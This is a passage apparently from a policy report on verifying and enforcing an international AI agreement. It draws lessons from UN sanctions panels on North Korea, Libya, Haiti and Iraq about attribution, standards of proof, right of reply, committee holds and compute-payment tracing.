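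These large thefts can make a trend misleading. Chainalysis calculated that the average loss per suspected North Korean attack rose from $50.65 million in 2021 to $185.65 million in 2026 (Lee, 2026, *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say*). If Chainalysis's total for 2026 is close to TRM's, that average implies about 40 attacks. Excluding the Binance theft, the remaining 39 would average about $27 million, well below the 2021 figure.

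### Who says it was North Korea

On 31 October, two days after the Binance theft, the FBI blamed North Korea for it. The FBI had investigated with the US Secret Service and the US tax authority's criminal investigators, according to Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. The FBI named TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking campaign that it had also blamed for the Bybit theft. President Trump said the same day, "We don't know if it's North Korea."

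The FBI published a list of addresses that held the stolen money and asked the industry to block transactions from them (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). Anyone can use the list to check on the public ledger where the money went. The ledger does not show who controls the addresses, so the FBI's claim about who does depends on other evidence, such as malware, servers or intelligence.

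Private companies supply much of the evidence in these cases. Lee reports that blockchain tracing firms and the FBI identified TraderTraitor as the thief. The MSMT also drew on private companies' research. These firms sell tracing services to governments and exchanges, and outsiders cannot fully check how they decide who owns an address. When several firms agree, they may be relying on the same clues. The agreement between the FBI and the tracing firms is still substantial evidence for the attribution. But China or Russia could reasonably ask to see more before accepting it, and a panel that bought all its analysis from American companies would have little further evidence to give them.

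An AI panel could avoid some of this dependence by employing its own analysts and requiring contractors to disclose their methods to it. Its reports could also separate what the ledger shows from what the panel infers about the people involved.

### How AI may change evasion

In *Algorithms of Evasion*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, Arnold (2026) argues that AI will let sanctions evaders work faster and on a larger scale. Arnold was the North Korea panel's finance expert from 2019 to 2021. He points out that investigators often catch evaders through the mistakes people make when managing many shell companies. AI could fill in forms consistently and produce convincing supporting documents. Investigators would then find fewer slips like the North Korean passport number in Hong Kong.

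Much of this is a forecast. Arnold's firmest evidence that North Koreans use AI concerns a different activity, IT workers writing job applications and disguising their faces in online interviews. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, said in 2025 that evidence on AI and the financing of weapons programmes was too new to support conclusions. Greig describes thousands of "seemingly automated" transactions in the Binance case, but ordinary software could have produced them.

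Better forgeries would make records from independent parties more valuable. Even a forger who can write a flawless invoice cannot easily make a utility's meter readings or a foreign bank's records match it. Arnold suggests that banks use AI to check trade documents for contradictions, such as a shipment of textiles that weighs as much as machinery.

### Payments for AI computing

An AI panel might look for payments like those for a 29-day training run of 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 chips. The costs below assume the same $50,000 per chip, $200 a month per kilowatt of data centre space, $80 per megawatt-hour of electricity and $2 an hour to rent a chip.

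| Payment | Approximate cost | What it could reveal | Why it may look ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying servers | $500 million | Buyer, seller and rough number of chips | Cloud companies and distributors place orders this large |
| Leasing 14 megawatts of space | $2.8 million a month | Tenant, site and size | The lease need not say what the computers do |
| Electricity | $800,000 a month | When the site is in use | Many factories use as much |
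| Renting chips from a cloud company | $14 million in total | Customer and provider | The bill may be for running models or other work |

Buying the chips involves by far the largest payment, which a new company with little income would have trouble explaining. Renting them for one run costs $14 million, less than 3 per cent as much. Many legitimate customers spend that much on cloud computing, and a customer could spread the work over several providers, so a bank would have little chance of recognising the payment as a violation.

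The absence of expected payments may be more revealing. In the American smuggling case of March 2026, a company in Southeast Asia allegedly posed as the end user of $2.5 billion worth of servers. At the prices above, that would be about 50,000 chips, which would need about 70 megawatts. A real end user would have been paying for a building and power on that scale. A legitimate distributor would not have made those payments, but it would have identified itself as a distributor.

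Banks would struggle to make such comparisons alone. The buyer may pay for servers through one bank and rent through another, and privacy laws limit what banks can share. Arnold cites a bank in Singapore that cannot train its detection software on a London bank's transactions. He also reports a Bank for International Settlements test in which AI models were 26 per cent better at identifying new patterns of crime. That test used retail payments, which are far more numerous than server orders, so an AI panel could not assume the same improvement.

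False alarms would be another problem. Suppose 20,000 companies buy AI servers in a year and 20 of them are fronts. A test that catches 90 per cent of the fronts and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others would produce about 418 alerts, only 18 of them correct. The panel said in its 2017 report to the UN Security Council that banks could detect some illicit payments themselves, but that intelligence from governments remained critical.

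Existing controls are also uneven. The U.S. Treasury's *2026 National Proliferation Financing Risk Assessment* (2026) cites a round of international reviews in which fewer than 20 per cent of jurisdictions had effective controls on the financing of weapons programmes, and nearly half lacked an adequate legal framework. An AI agreement that relied on banks would face similar gaps, and it would be harder to enforce because most AI servers are legal.

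A simpler check would use the register of AI chips. The parties could require every large payment for registered servers to include the sale's number in the register. A bank would only have to confirm that the number existed and that the buyer and amount matched, without judging the buyer's motives. Arnold recommends that governments make cloud companies verify the identity of anyone renting large amounts of computing power. He wants to stop AI-run evasion schemes, but rental records with verified identities would also help a panel find customers who split a training run between providers.

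Both checks would work best against buyers who need foreign chips or foreign cloud companies. A Chinese agency buying Chinese chips could pay in renminbi through a Chinese bank, and an American agency could pay an American supplier through a bank at home. Neither payment would need to cross a border, and only the government under investigation, its banks and its suppliers could show it to a panel.

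## Standards of proof, right of reply and naming: the Libya panel

Panels seldom obtain all the records they ask for, so they have to decide when partial evidence justifies a public accusation. The Security Council has not set a binding standard of proof for them. Panels usually refer to S/2006/997, a 2006 report by a working group of Council members. *Resolution 1732* (2006) took note of the report's methods "with interest" and asked the Council's subsidiary bodies to take note of them too.

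### The Libya panel's rules

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya set out its rules in an annex to its March 2021 report. It follows the 2006 standards in relying, where possible, on genuine documents and on what its experts have seen and photographed. When the experts cannot inspect something themselves, they look for several independent sources and give more weight to first-hand witnesses. They do not use social media posts as evidence unless independent or technical sources confirm them.

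The panel also accepts officials' public statements as true unless it establishes otherwise. This is surprisingly trusting in a war where governments and companies denied sending weapons, though the panel did reject denials that its evidence contradicted.

At least five of the Libya panel's six experts must agree to adopt a finding, so a single member cannot remove it, whereas one member could on the North Korea panel. All six must agree to recommend putting someone on the sanctions list.

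The right of reply is the chance to answer a finding before or after publication. The Libya panel treats it as the norm because "the mere naming" of a person or company can harm them. The panel may withhold it if a warning would endanger a source, obstruct humanitarian aid or let a suspect move assets. The panel says it offered the chance to reply in most incidents, so some of the accused may have had no chance to answer before publication.

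### How certain the panel has to be

The annex contradicts itself on the standard of proof. For human rights violations, it says the panel needs "reasonable grounds to believe" that an incident occurred and who was responsible. The next sentence gives the standard as "beyond a reasonable doubt", which is far more demanding. The International Criminal Court, for example, can issue an arrest warrant on reasonable grounds but needs proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict.

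Elsewhere the panel used a standard between the two. It concluded "on a balance of probability" that SADAT, a Turkish military consultancy, was active in Libya, which SADAT denied.

| Standard | Meaning | Typical legal use | Use in the 2021 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds to believe | The evidence supports a reasonable suspicion | Arrest warrants | Human rights violations |
| Balance of probability | More likely than not | Civil cases in common-law countries | SADAT's activity in Libya |
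| Beyond a reasonable doubt | No reasonable alternative explanation remains | Criminal convictions | Human rights violations, in the following sentence |

For most breaches of the arms embargo, the panel promises only the "highest achievable" standard of proof. This commits the experts to finding the best evidence they can, but that evidence may still be weak, so the standard does not show how certain they are. The panel labels shipments "confirmed" or "highly probable", but it does not say what probability either label represents.

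Even if a panel adopted the criminal standard of proof, its procedure could still give the accused much less protection than a criminal trial. A court can compel witnesses to appear, and the defence can question them and examine the evidence. The Libya panel keeps some of its evidence in a secure archive to protect its sources, so an accused company may have to respond to allegations without seeing all the evidence. One could argue that a less demanding procedure is acceptable because sanctions are meant to prevent harm rather than punish. That argument is more convincing when a panel recommends an investigation than when it publishes a finding that someone broke the embargo.

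### Deliveries by named governments

The 2021 report called the arms embargo "totally ineffective" and listed violations by date, equipment and responsible government. It attributed 21 of the 25 entries for forces allied to the UN-recognised government in Tripoli to Türkiye. It held the governments of the United Arab Emirates, Russia, Jordan, Egypt and Syria responsible for supplying or training Khalifa Haftar's forces.

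The panel also accused the United States of a violation, for flying a captured Russian-made air defence system out of Libya. It had asked for a response in July 2020, and the American reply in January 2021 contained no relevant information.

Some of the best evidence concerns the *Bana*, a cargo ship that left the Turkish port of Mersin on 24 January 2020 with Tunisia as its declared destination. It switched off its tracking signal, but a fuel receipt showed that it was in Tripoli on 29 January. Italy seized the ship in Genoa on 6 February and arrested its captain. Three crew members testified that the ship had carried tanks and rocket launchers to Tripoli, where Libyan and Turkish soldiers supervised the unloading. Crew photographs showed a howitzer and an anti-aircraft gun on board and a Turkish frigate alongside. The receipt, the photographs and the testimony support one another, so the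 finding would still hold if any one of them were wrong.

Documents for a flight by Azee Air, a Kazakh cargo airline, from Abu Dhabi on 20 January 2020 named different recipients. One named a charity's office in Egypt, and another named a unit of the Emirati armed forces.

Other entries are much harder to check. For a Turkish jamming system called Koral, the table cites only confidential sources.

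Some findings also depend on a disputable reading of the law. The panel found five governments in "non-compliance" because they had not inspected suspicious cargo bound for Libya, although by the panel's own account the Council had only "urged" states to make such inspections. A government could accept all the panel's facts and still reasonably deny that it had broken a rule. The drafters of an AI agreement could avoid this problem by listing the duties whose breach a panel may call a violation.

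### Project Opus

Project Opus was a private military operation to help Haftar capture Tripoli. According to the panel, its organisers planned to supply armed helicopters, surveillance aircraft, boats to intercept ships, and a team to select targets. The plan also provided for kidnapping or killing people in Libya whom the organisers considered valuable targets.

The organisers first tried to buy surplus helicopters from Jordan, which suspended the sale on 18 June 2019. They quickly bought six helicopters and three planes elsewhere, and their men reached Benghazi about a week later. Haftar was unimpressed by the replacement aircraft and threatened the managers. On 29 June, 20 of the men left for Malta, 350 nautical miles away, in two inflatable boats and had to abandon one on the way. A second deployment in April and May 2020 also failed.

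The panel found that three companies in the United Arab Emirates had violated the embargo, as had their managers, Christiaan Durrant and Amanda Perry, and the leader of the team on the ground, Stephen Lodge. It also accused Erik Prince, the American founder of the security company Blackwater, and said he had proposed the operation to Haftar in Cairo in about April 2019. Companies Prince controlled owned the three planes, which left for the operation before anyone had paid for them or made the normal checks. The panel reasoned that nobody else could have arranged the sales so fast.

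The planes' ownership and early departure are good evidence that someone with authority in those companies helped the operation. The panel inferred that it had to be Prince, and in court his lawyers could have asked who else could have released the planes. The panel published an annex of about 120 pages on the operation, so readers could examine the case in detail, but only after the accusation had become news.

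The committee received the report on Thursday 18 February 2021, and the Associated Press had the section on Opus by Saturday. The committee did not discuss the report until 5 March. Prince's lawyer, Matthew Schwartz, denied the accusations, according to Reuters' *Blackwater founder Erik Prince accused of helping evade UN Libya sanctions*. TribLive quoted him as saying Prince had "absolutely nothing to do with any operation in Libya in 2019". After the accusation and denial were reported, the public waited more than two weeks to see the evidence.

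According to *UN report finds Trump ally violated Libya arms embargo*, Prince had not cooperated with the panel's inquiry and could face a UN travel ban. The committee is not known to have listed him or the other three. The United Arab Emirates, where the companies were based, had not answered any of the panel's requests for information about the operation when the panel reported.

### What the panel showed about the Kargu-2

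The most widely quoted part of the 548-page report is a short passage about the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. An operator can fly it manually or let it operate autonomously, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone*. The panel identified the drone in Libya on 27 May 2020 and held Türkiye responsible for the delivery.

The passage says that armed drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons "such as" the Kargu-2 hunted down Haftar's retreating forces. It adds that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. News organisations around the world reported that, for the first time, a drone might have attacked people without human control.

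The panel's wording does not establish that. The "or" leaves open which type of weapon carried out any particular attack, and the sentence about programming describes what the weapons could do. The passage gives no date, place or victim for an autonomous strike. Its only reference for the Kargu-2 is a one-page infographic. For the wider account of the fighting, the panel gives a general list that includes confidential military sources, UN reports, articles by researchers and social media commentary. Readers cannot tell which, if any, supports the claim about programming.

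The next paragraph of the report mentions "significant casualties", but this appears to refer to Haftar's air defence systems rather than to people attacked by the Kargu-2. In a 2021 article for The Verge, reprinted by Rešlová in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, James Vincent took it to mean casualties among Haftar's forces, though he noted that the panel never said outright that drones had killed people without supervision. Zachary Kallenborn, a specialist he interviewed, thought the passage "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning in the attack, while another, Jack McDonald of King's College London, said we don't necessarily know whether anyone had used the Kargu-2 autonomously.

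The chief executive of STM, the drone's maker, denied the claim, saying an operator has to press a button to attack, according to the EurAsian Times. Ismail Demir, then head of Türkiye's defence procurement agency, also denied it and said Turkish forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order (TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*). Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) cites unnamed sources who said the drones flew to the target area autonomously and operators then decided whether to strike. STM and the Turkish government had an obvious interest in denying the claim. But STM is not on the panel's list of companies it wrote to, which suggests that the panel never put the claim to STM.

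Wreckage could not have shown whether a person or the software chose the target because, as Kallenborn pointed out, a Kargu-2 looks the same either way. According to *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, an article from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), even examining the inside of such a weapon will not always reveal what it can do. Markings and parts can identify the model and sometimes the buyer, but the software's actions leave evidence only in data, such as a flight log on a memory chip that survives the explosion.

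Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* argues that full autonomy is hard to establish without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals. An absence of signals during the attack would show that nobody was steering the drone, but an operator could have chosen the target before the signals stopped. To show that the software chose the target, the panel would have needed the drone's targeting records or testimony from the people who launched it.

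The panel said another Turkish drone, the Anka, had "probably" provided intelligence during the same offensive, but it did not qualify its claim about the Kargu-2 in this way. Later writers made that claim stronger. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites the panel for one of the first documented cases of autonomous weapons making targeting decisions without direct human control, and dates it to 2021 instead of 2020. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) is more accurate. It says that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, but that governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether anyone has used such weapons without human oversight.

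### What naming does

Companies and national authorities can act on a panel's findings without waiting for the committee. Banks and insurers did so with the North Korea panel's reports. In the Libya case, the insurers of the tanker *Jal Laxmi* and its cargo joined several governments and an EU naval operation in May 2020 to stop Haftar's forces from using the ship to supply fuel at sea. Kazakhstan suspended Azee Air's operating licence for six months on 21 April 2020, while the Libya panel was in talks with the country's aviation authority and almost a year before the panel's report came out.

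The airline's suspension grounded its aircraft only briefly. The owner of one plane quickly leased it to another operator and then sold it. That plane had three operators and three national registrations within 18 months. The panel therefore recommended sanctions on the aircraft themselves, such as landing bans. Naming an AI company could have a similarly brief effect if its owners could move the chips to a new company, so an AI panel should also publish the chips' serial numbers.

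On 14 April 2026 the Council unanimously extended the Libya panel's mandate until August 2027, according to UNSMIL, the UN mission in Libya. The mandate would otherwise have ended on 15 May, as the resolution's text in the Dutch government's Officiële Bekendmakingen shows.

The panel's recent reports allege large-scale oil smuggling. In August 2026 the chairman of Libya's Presidential Council, Mohamed al-Menfi, sent them to the prosecutor general and asked for an investigation of Arkenu Chemicals Company in particular, according to Xinhua's *Libya's Presidential Council refers UN reports on illegal oil exports to prosecutor* (2026). He also wanted the authorities to trace related money abroad. The referral gives the findings to a prosecutor who can demand bank records, though it is not a criminal charge.

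The committee sometimes acts as well. In July 2026 it put the tanker *Avax* on the sanctions list for a year over an attempt to export Libyan oil illegally, as reported in Alwasat News' *مجلس الأمن يدرج سفينة على قائمة العقوبات لمحاولتها تصدير النفط الليبي*.

### No appeal for the wrongly named

An innocent company can lose its bank, insurer or licence for the same reasons as a guilty one. The 2021 report shows how easily this could happen. One table lists the Japanese shipping company Mitsui OSK Lines under "confirmed violations" for carrying more than 600 off-road vehicles that Haftar's forces could fit with weapons. A footnote to a different table says the company could not reasonably have known that the shipment broke the embargo, but a bank employee searching for the company's name might never see it.

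People on a UN sanctions list can ask to be removed from it. Those on the list for Al-Qaida and Islamic State apply to an independent ombudsperson, and those on other lists send a request through a UN office. People whom a panel has named but the committee has not listed can use neither procedure, and they usually cannot sue the experts, who have immunity.

In reply to the panel, a lawyer in the Azee Air case disputed its use of flight-tracking data, arguing that pilots could not switch parts of the system on and off and that coverage of North Africa was patchy. The panel checked with Kazakhstan's aviation authority and an independent technical source, and both contradicted him. He then asked the panel to send the authority a "clearance letter", but the panel refused because it reports to the committee. The panel had properly checked his technical objection, but he could not take the result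 to an independent body.

A review of UN sanctions posted on the Cyber Policy Portal recommends that investigators from bodies such as the international criminal tribunals train panels in standards of investigation. It also recommends a set procedure for discussing draft reports with governments. Both would reduce mistakes, but neither would help a company once a published report had named it. An AI agreement could provide for a reviewer who could see the confidential evidence and order a correction. The panel would then have to print the correction beside the original finding and notify the banks and regulators that had received the finding.

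### The North Korea report of 2018

Governments that are shown a draft can correct it, but they can also press for changes. In August 2018 the North Korea panel gave its mid-term report to the committee, and journalists soon obtained copies. Russia objected to parts of it and held up its publication. The panel then revised the text.

In September the US ambassador to the UN, Nikki Haley, said Russia had pressed the panel to remove violations by Russian actors from its report. The United States blocked the revised version and demanded the original. Her Russian counterpart, Vassily Nebenzia, answered that the United States had politicised the panel's work. The UN published neither version. The Iran panel's 2011 report had also not been published.

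Outsiders could not tell whether the experts had corrected a mistake or given in to pressure, because the panel published no explanation of the changes. Because of the leak, governments were also arguing about findings that most readers had seen only in news stories. An AI agreement could fix a publication date that no government could move. Governments and companies could submit replies before then, and the panel would print them in full and explain each change it made in response.

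### What an AI panel would need to prove

If a public accusation cut the value of a $1 trillion AI laboratory or cloud firm by 2 per cent, its shareholders would lose $20 billion. An AI panel should therefore state separately what it has established about the hardware, its use and the people responsible.

| Statement | Evidence that could support it | Evidence that would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
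| A site holds controlled chips | Signed messages from a sample of chips, matched to delivery records | A satellite image or a single invoice |
| Someone carried out a prohibited training run there | Computing logs or saved copies of the model, consistent with the site's power use | A high electricity bill |
| A particular laboratory was responsible | Account and payment records tied to the run, or consistent testimony from several employees | Proof that the laboratory once bought the chips |
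| The cloud firm knew | Internal messages or warnings that it ignored | The fact that the run used its servers |

The panel would have to be very sure of each statement, because doubts accumulate. Suppose it is 90 per cent certain that the chips were there, 90 per cent certain that, if so, they were used for a prohibited run, and 90 per cent certain that, if both are true, the laboratory was responsible. The chance that the whole accusation is right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. That would meet the balance-of-probabilities standard, but more than a quarter of such accusations would be wrong. To be 95 per cent sure of the whole accusation, the panel would need to be about 98 per cent sure of each part.

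Reasonable grounds would be enough to open an investigation or send a confidential letter. Before publicly accusing a company of a prohibited training run, the panel should have evidence that comes close to meeting the criminal standard and at least one record of what the software did. The company should also have time, perhaps 30 days, to answer with its own logs, unless a warning would let it destroy evidence.

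A guilty laboratory could try to exploit this standard by keeping no logs or refusing to hand them over. The agreement could make either a violation in itself. The panel could then name the laboratory for withholding its records, which is easy to prove, without claiming to know what it had trained.

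## How sanctions committees decide: consensus and holds

When a panel recommends a listing, the sanctions committee decides on it under its own guidelines. The Haiti committee's rules, in the UN Security Council's *Guidelines of the Committee for the Conduct of Its Work* (2023), are a useful example because they set time limits for most stages.

### A proposed listing, step by step

Suppose the Haiti panel reports that a trader has sold rifles to a gang and recommends listing him. A government then has to request the listing, because the guidelines provide for requests from states. Any UN member can do this, whether or not it sits on the committee. The request describes the evidence, which may include the panel's report, and gives details such as a passport number so that banks and border guards can identify him. The committee requires "adequate evidence", which is vaguer than courts' standards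 of proof.

The chair circulates the proposal under the no-objection procedure. Members normally have five working days to object in writing, though the chair can shorten this to about two in urgent cases. A member that wants more time can place a hold. If the chair circulated the proposal on Monday 1 February 2027, the timetable would be as follows.

| Date | Stage | Result if no member objects |
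|---|---|---|
| 8 February | The five working days end | The trader goes on the list by the next working day, unless a member has placed a hold |
| 8 August | The six-month limit on holds runs out | He goes on the list, unless the committee allows more time |
| 8 November | The longest possible extension ends | He goes on the list |

An objection at any point stops the listing, and the guidelines do not require the objector to give reasons. The chair can try to broker an agreement and, if that fails, refer the matter to the Council.

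While one hold is in place, other members can add their own. The proposal stays pending until every member with a hold has lifted it, one of those members objects, or the time limit expires. The Secretariat tells the committee about each hold, but the committee normally meets in private, so the public may never learn of the delay. A hold also lapses when the member that placed it leaves the Council, which limits elected members, who serve two years, but not permanent members.

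If there were no six-month limit, a member could block a listing indefinitely without ever opposing it, much as holds tied up many of Iraq's import contracts in the 1990s. Under the Haiti rules, a member that wants to keep blocking a listing eventually has to object in front of fourteen other governments. That may deter a government that merely finds the listing inconvenient, but not one determined to protect the trader.

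The trader can go on the list because nobody objected, and inaction can also keep him there if he later asks to come off. He can apply through a UN office called the Focal Point, which consults the states concerned. If none of them responds within three months, committee members have one more month to recommend his removal. If no member does, his request fails.

These time limits would be too long for an AI agreement. During a six-month hold, a company with 10,000 smuggled chips could complete six training runs of 10^25 FLOP. An AI agreement could limit holds to two weeks, or suspend chip sales to the company during a hold. A suspension would give the company's government a reason to want a quick decision.

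### Fifteen possible blocks in the committee, five in the Council

Any of the fifteen members can stop a proposal in a committee. In the Council, only the five permanent members can do so alone.

Suppose each member independently has a 5 per cent chance of opposing a listing. The chance that all fifteen let it through the committee is 0.95^15, or about 46 per cent. In the Council, the chance that none of the five permanent members vetoes it is 0.95^5, or about 77 per cent, and the other members would almost certainly provide enough votes to pass it.

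Real governments do not decide independently of one another, so the gap is probably smaller. It disappears when the objector is a permanent member. Russia, for example, can block a listing in the committee and then veto it if it is sent to the Council.

### What committees have done with panels' work

The North Korea committee has one of the worst records. Penton-Voak, the panel's former coordinator, wrote in 38 North in 2024 that the committee had taken no concrete action since 2017 on any panel recommendation about implementing the sanctions. He explained that members only repeated the positions their governments took in the Council. Russia and China had shown no interest in enforcing the sanctions since at least 2019, while the United States, the United Kingdom and France wanted to tighten them.

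His account may be slightly too bleak. The committee did agree in January 2021 on how to convert tons of fuel into barrels, although that settled a technical dispute and penalised nobody.

Penton-Voak also acknowledged that the committee approved humanitarian exemptions efficiently. The same fifteen members, deciding by consensus, could approve a shipment of medical equipment but not act against a smuggler, probably because their interests were compatible on aid. China and Russia have argued for easing the sanctions because of their effect on ordinary North Koreans, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2026), and Western governments have little reason to obstruct aid.

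Other committees have done more. The Haiti committee listed two people in 2024. In 2025 the Council added two more through a resolution, and two gangs also went on the list, according to Security Council Report's *Briefing by the Outgoing Chairs of the Security Council's Subsidiary Bodies* (2025). The Yemen committee agreed to follow up on four of its panel's recommendations, its chair said in the UN Security Council's *Briefing by Chairs of subsidiary bodies of the Security Council* (2023). In 2022 it also sent seven communications to three recipients about how the sanctions were being applied.

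These numbers are modest, and Kapoor lists the failure to implement recommendations among the general problems of panels' work. But they show that consensus does not always lead to paralysis. An AI committee would probably struggle most with a case involving a leading American or Chinese company, and much less with one involving a small reseller that no government wanted to defend.

### The 2026 deadlock over chairs

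Members also have to agree on who chairs each committee. They treat the appointments as a package, so a dispute about one committee can leave all of them without a chair. The elected members agree on a list, which the permanent members then have to approve. Members are supposed to agree provisionally on the next year's chairs by 1 October, but they have never met that target, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The appointments for 2025 were not made until 29 May.

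The negotiations for 2026 went even worse. The United States apparently opposed Colombia's bid to chair the Haiti committee, and Colombia dropped the bid in December 2025. The members then deadlocked over the Iran committee. Russia and China say the committee no longer exists and refuse any package that includes it, while the United States, the United Kingdom and France insist on including it.

Colombia proposed a compromise in which the Iran committee would meet to appoint its own chair, and the Council would then publish a list of all the other chairs. The three Western permanent members agreed to separate the appointments, which was a real concession. Russia and China apparently still objected, because the plan required a meeting of a committee they do not recognise.

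On 19 August the ten elected members and the five countries due to join them in 2027 protested publicly in a joint statement, calling the delay the longest in the Council's history (Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint press stakeout on subsidiary bodies*, 2026). Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group said Russia was retaliating for the return of the Iran sanctions, with China's implicit support (Massoud, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, 2026). Russia's ambassador blamed Western members for refusing to reconsider outdated sanctions.

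There is no clear evidence that the deadlock has ended. The Iran committee still had no chair in September. The November notice in Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* mentions a discussion of the North Korea committee's work but doesn't name a chair, while the notices for November 2024 and November 2025 did name one. This suggests the post was still empty, but the notice is short and may have left out the name.

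The committees have continued some of their work. The Council's president, a role that rotates monthly among members, has taken on the chairs' most urgent duties. Between March and June 2026, seven committees informally discussed panel reports under this arrangement. Presidents have also generally processed listing and exemption requests, and the Libya committee listed the tanker *Avax* in July.

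But committees have gone without briefings from UN agencies and, between reports, from their own experts. According to Security Council Report, some members apparently want to keep the committees' work to a minimum because normal business would reduce the pressure to reach a deal. A president can also decline a task for political reasons. China preferred not to circulate the Iran committee's report during its presidency in May, so Colombia circulated it in June.

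An AI agreement could avoid this problem by filling the chair automatically. Security Council Report discusses appointing chairs in alphabetical order, by regional rotation or by random draw, and letting a vice-chair take over if a post is vacant. Its main reservation is that countries might get committees that do not match their interests or capacities. That would be a smaller problem for an AI agreement, which might need only one or two committees.

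### The case for consensus

Consensus gives a major power a reason to stay in the system, because nobody can penalise its companies without its consent. It also makes decisions harder to disown, since any government that objected could have blocked them.

Overriding permanent members can weaken the institutions that administer sanctions. In 2025, the snapback mechanism formally restored UN sanctions on Iran despite opposition from Russia and China. Both governments have since refused to recognise the Iran committee, and their refusal has disrupted committees that have nothing to do with Iran.

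This argument has limits, however, because a state that agrees to a rule may not still support it years later. Russia and China voted for the North Korea sanctions but later lost interest in enforcing them.

Consensus also makes existing rules hard to change. If every revision of an AI agreement's compute threshold needed consensus, one government could keep an outdated threshold in place, or demand a concession in return for agreeing to update it.

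### Other rules an AI agreement could adopt

Majority voting would stop a single country from blocking decisions. The resolution to renew the Iran panel in September 2026 received eleven of fifteen votes, so it would have passed under a two-thirds rule with no veto power. But the United States and China would each worry that a hostile majority could shut their leading companies out of the chip market, and either might therefore stay out of the agreement.

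A milder version would take the vote away from the government whose company is accused and require all the other members to agree. China could not then protect a Chinese company by itself, but an ally on the committee still could. Letting decisions pass despite up to two objections from the other fourteen members would solve that problem. It would also make the choice of members far more contentious, because a government with fewer than three reliable allies on the committee could lose every case.

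The agreement could instead fix some penalties in advance. For example, a company that could not account for 1,000 registered chips might lose the right to buy more for 60 days, unless the committee voted to lift the suspension. The penalty has to follow directly from the finding, unlike the North Korea fuel cap, which had to wait for a committee notice.

Governments would probably accept automatic penalties only for breaches that are easy to check, such as missing chips or an undeclared data centre. They would be less willing to let eight experts trigger a penalty by concluding that a company had carried out a prohibited training run. Automatic penalties would also move political disputes to an earlier stage, because governments would have more reason to influence who sat on the panel and how the agreement defined each breach.

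Governments would give up less if reports could be published without the committee's approval, since they would keep their say over penalties. Publication can also be effective even when a committee does nothing, as the response of banks and insurers showed in the North Korea case.

Governments might share less intelligence with a panel whose reports they could not block, so the panel would have to let them protect their sources. An American or Chinese AI company could also lose more from a public accusation than a small trading firm would from a formal listing, and its government might demand control over publication as a condition of joining. The other parties would do better to offer that government a longer right of reply, because a government that could block publication could hide a violation even from the states that were complying.

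## Approving dual-use imports in advance: Iraq, 1990 to 2003

The 661 Committee, named after the resolution that created it, is the only sanctions committee that has licensed most of a country's legal imports contract by contract; a later procurement channel for Iran covered only goods related to its nuclear programme. A single government on the committee could use a hold to stop Iraq from buying locomotives, whereas in most sanctions regimes a hold delays the listing of a person or company.

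After the war over Kuwait ended in February 1991, the Council kept its trade embargo in place to make Iraq disarm. Later that year it offered to let Iraq sell some oil to pay for food and medicine. Iraq's leaders refused, fearing that relief would reduce the pressure on the Council to lift the sanctions altogether. They accepted a revised offer in May 1996. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* describes the programme, Oil-for-Food, as a temporary exception to the embargo. The programme lasted until 2003 and handled more than $100 billion in transactions, according to the Independent Inquiry Committee's *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005). The UN set up that inquiry after allegations of corruption, and Paul Volcker, a former head of the US central bank, chaired it.

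### A contract's route to Iraq

Iraq's oil customers paid into a UN-controlled escrow account at the French bank BNP in New York. Between 53 and 59 per cent of the money was to buy goods for central and southern Iraq, and 13 per cent was for the Kurdish north, where UN agencies did most of the buying. Most of the rest compensated victims of the invasion of Kuwait.

In the autumn of 2002, a German company's contract to sell water pumps to the Iraqi government would have gone through seven stages.

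1. An Iraqi ministry chose the company and agreed a price. The pumps had to be on a distribution plan, which Iraq proposed and the Secretary-General approved for each six-month phase.
2. The company gave the contract to the German government, whose mission in New York sent it to the UN Office of the Iraq Programme, the part of the Secretariat that ran Oil-for-Food.
3. The office had ten working days to check the paperwork and register the application. Its customs experts also looked at the price.
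4. Weapons experts from UNMOVIC, the UN's inspection body for Iraq, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compared the pumps with a list of dual-use goods. If the pumps were not on the list, the office approved the contract.
5. If they were on the list, the 661 Committee considered the contract under the no-objection procedure.
6. Inspectors from a private company checked the pumps when they arrived at one of four approved entry points.
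7. BNP paid the German company from the escrow account.

The seller got no money until the goods had arrived, so it had a strong reason to follow the procedure. An AI agreement could similarly make payment for chips depend on a check at the data centre where the buyer said it would install them.

A check at the border would be weaker. Iraqi ministries ordered goods for the military and intelligence services, which could not legally use the programme, and collected them after they passed inspection. The Ministry of Agriculture was the most frequent buyer of these diverted goods, which were most often vehicles, especially trucks.

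### Three ways to use a list

For the programme's first three years, the 661 Committee reviewed every goods contract. The Council gradually changed this by adopting lists.

| Resolution | Goods on the list | Rule for listed goods | Rule for other goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1051 (March 1996) | Items that could help make banned weapons | Iraq and the exporter's government notify weapons inspectors; the Committee also reviews the contract | The Committee reviews the contract |
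| 1284 (December 1999) | Food, medicine and other goods with no foreseeable military use | The Secretariat approves the contract | The Committee reviews the contract |
| 1409 (May 2002) | Goods with possible military uses | The Committee reviews the contract | The Secretariat approves the contract |

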